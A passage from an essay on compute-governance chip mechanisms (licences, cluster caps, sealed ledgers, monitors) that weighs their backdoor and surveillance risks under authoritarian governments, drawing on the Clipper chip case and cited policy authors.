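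The flaw Blaze found in the Clipper chip supports only part of Ball's argument, because it let callers prevent the government from listening but did not let strangers listen. The telephone hack did give strangers access. The two cases suggest that determined evaders may escape a compulsory mechanism while honest users remain exposed to anyone who breaks into it. The Clipper chip also shows that splitting a key between two agencies offers little protection if both belong to the same government.

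Designers of chip mechanisms reply that the mechanisms do not need a backdoor. CNAS names the Clipper chip as a design to avoid and prefers the example of the iPhone's security module, which blocks unauthorised software without giving officials a way to read the phone's contents. O'Gara and colleagues recommend publishing how a mechanism works and sharing data only with the owner's knowledge and consent. Aarne and Petrie add that users would always know what they were proving and could refuse an illegal demand.

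This reply is convincing for sealed ledgers and threshold proofs, because each holder keeps its own random numbers and there is no master key to steal. It is less convincing for caps and licences, since a thief with the signing keys could disconnect clusters or turn chips off. Requiring several signatures would help, because a thief would need several keys. The reply is weakest for a monitor that examines the computations, which is what Ball had in mind. A law that allowed only fixed pass-or-fail questions and banned access to a chip's memory would remove much of the danger.

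### What authoritarian governments can already do

O'Gara and colleagues doubt that chip mechanisms would add much to existing surveillance. This is reasonable in the case of people who rent chips, because police can already demand customer records from a cloud company, and those records reveal far more than a chip's pass-or-fail result.

It is less reasonable for someone who runs a model offline at home, because street cameras and internet filters cannot show what that computer is doing. High electricity use may suggest that something powerful is running, but a signed reply from an H100 would identify the chip and confirm that it still worked.

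The argument also covers only surveillance, but some mechanisms give a government new means of control. A government could use a licensing system to switch off a newspaper's server, which it cannot do with facial recognition. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that licences issued by an owner's own government would give that government substantially more power over individual users.

The right to refuse a check gives little protection where refusal leads to prison. A sealed ledger could make matters worse, because the police could order a researcher with four chips to open an entry and then use the published code to verify the answer. Without the ledger, the researcher might have admitted to one chip and hidden the other three. A cluster cap would be safer for the researcher, as long as the government cannot lower it alone, because it creates no entry to open and sends no reply.
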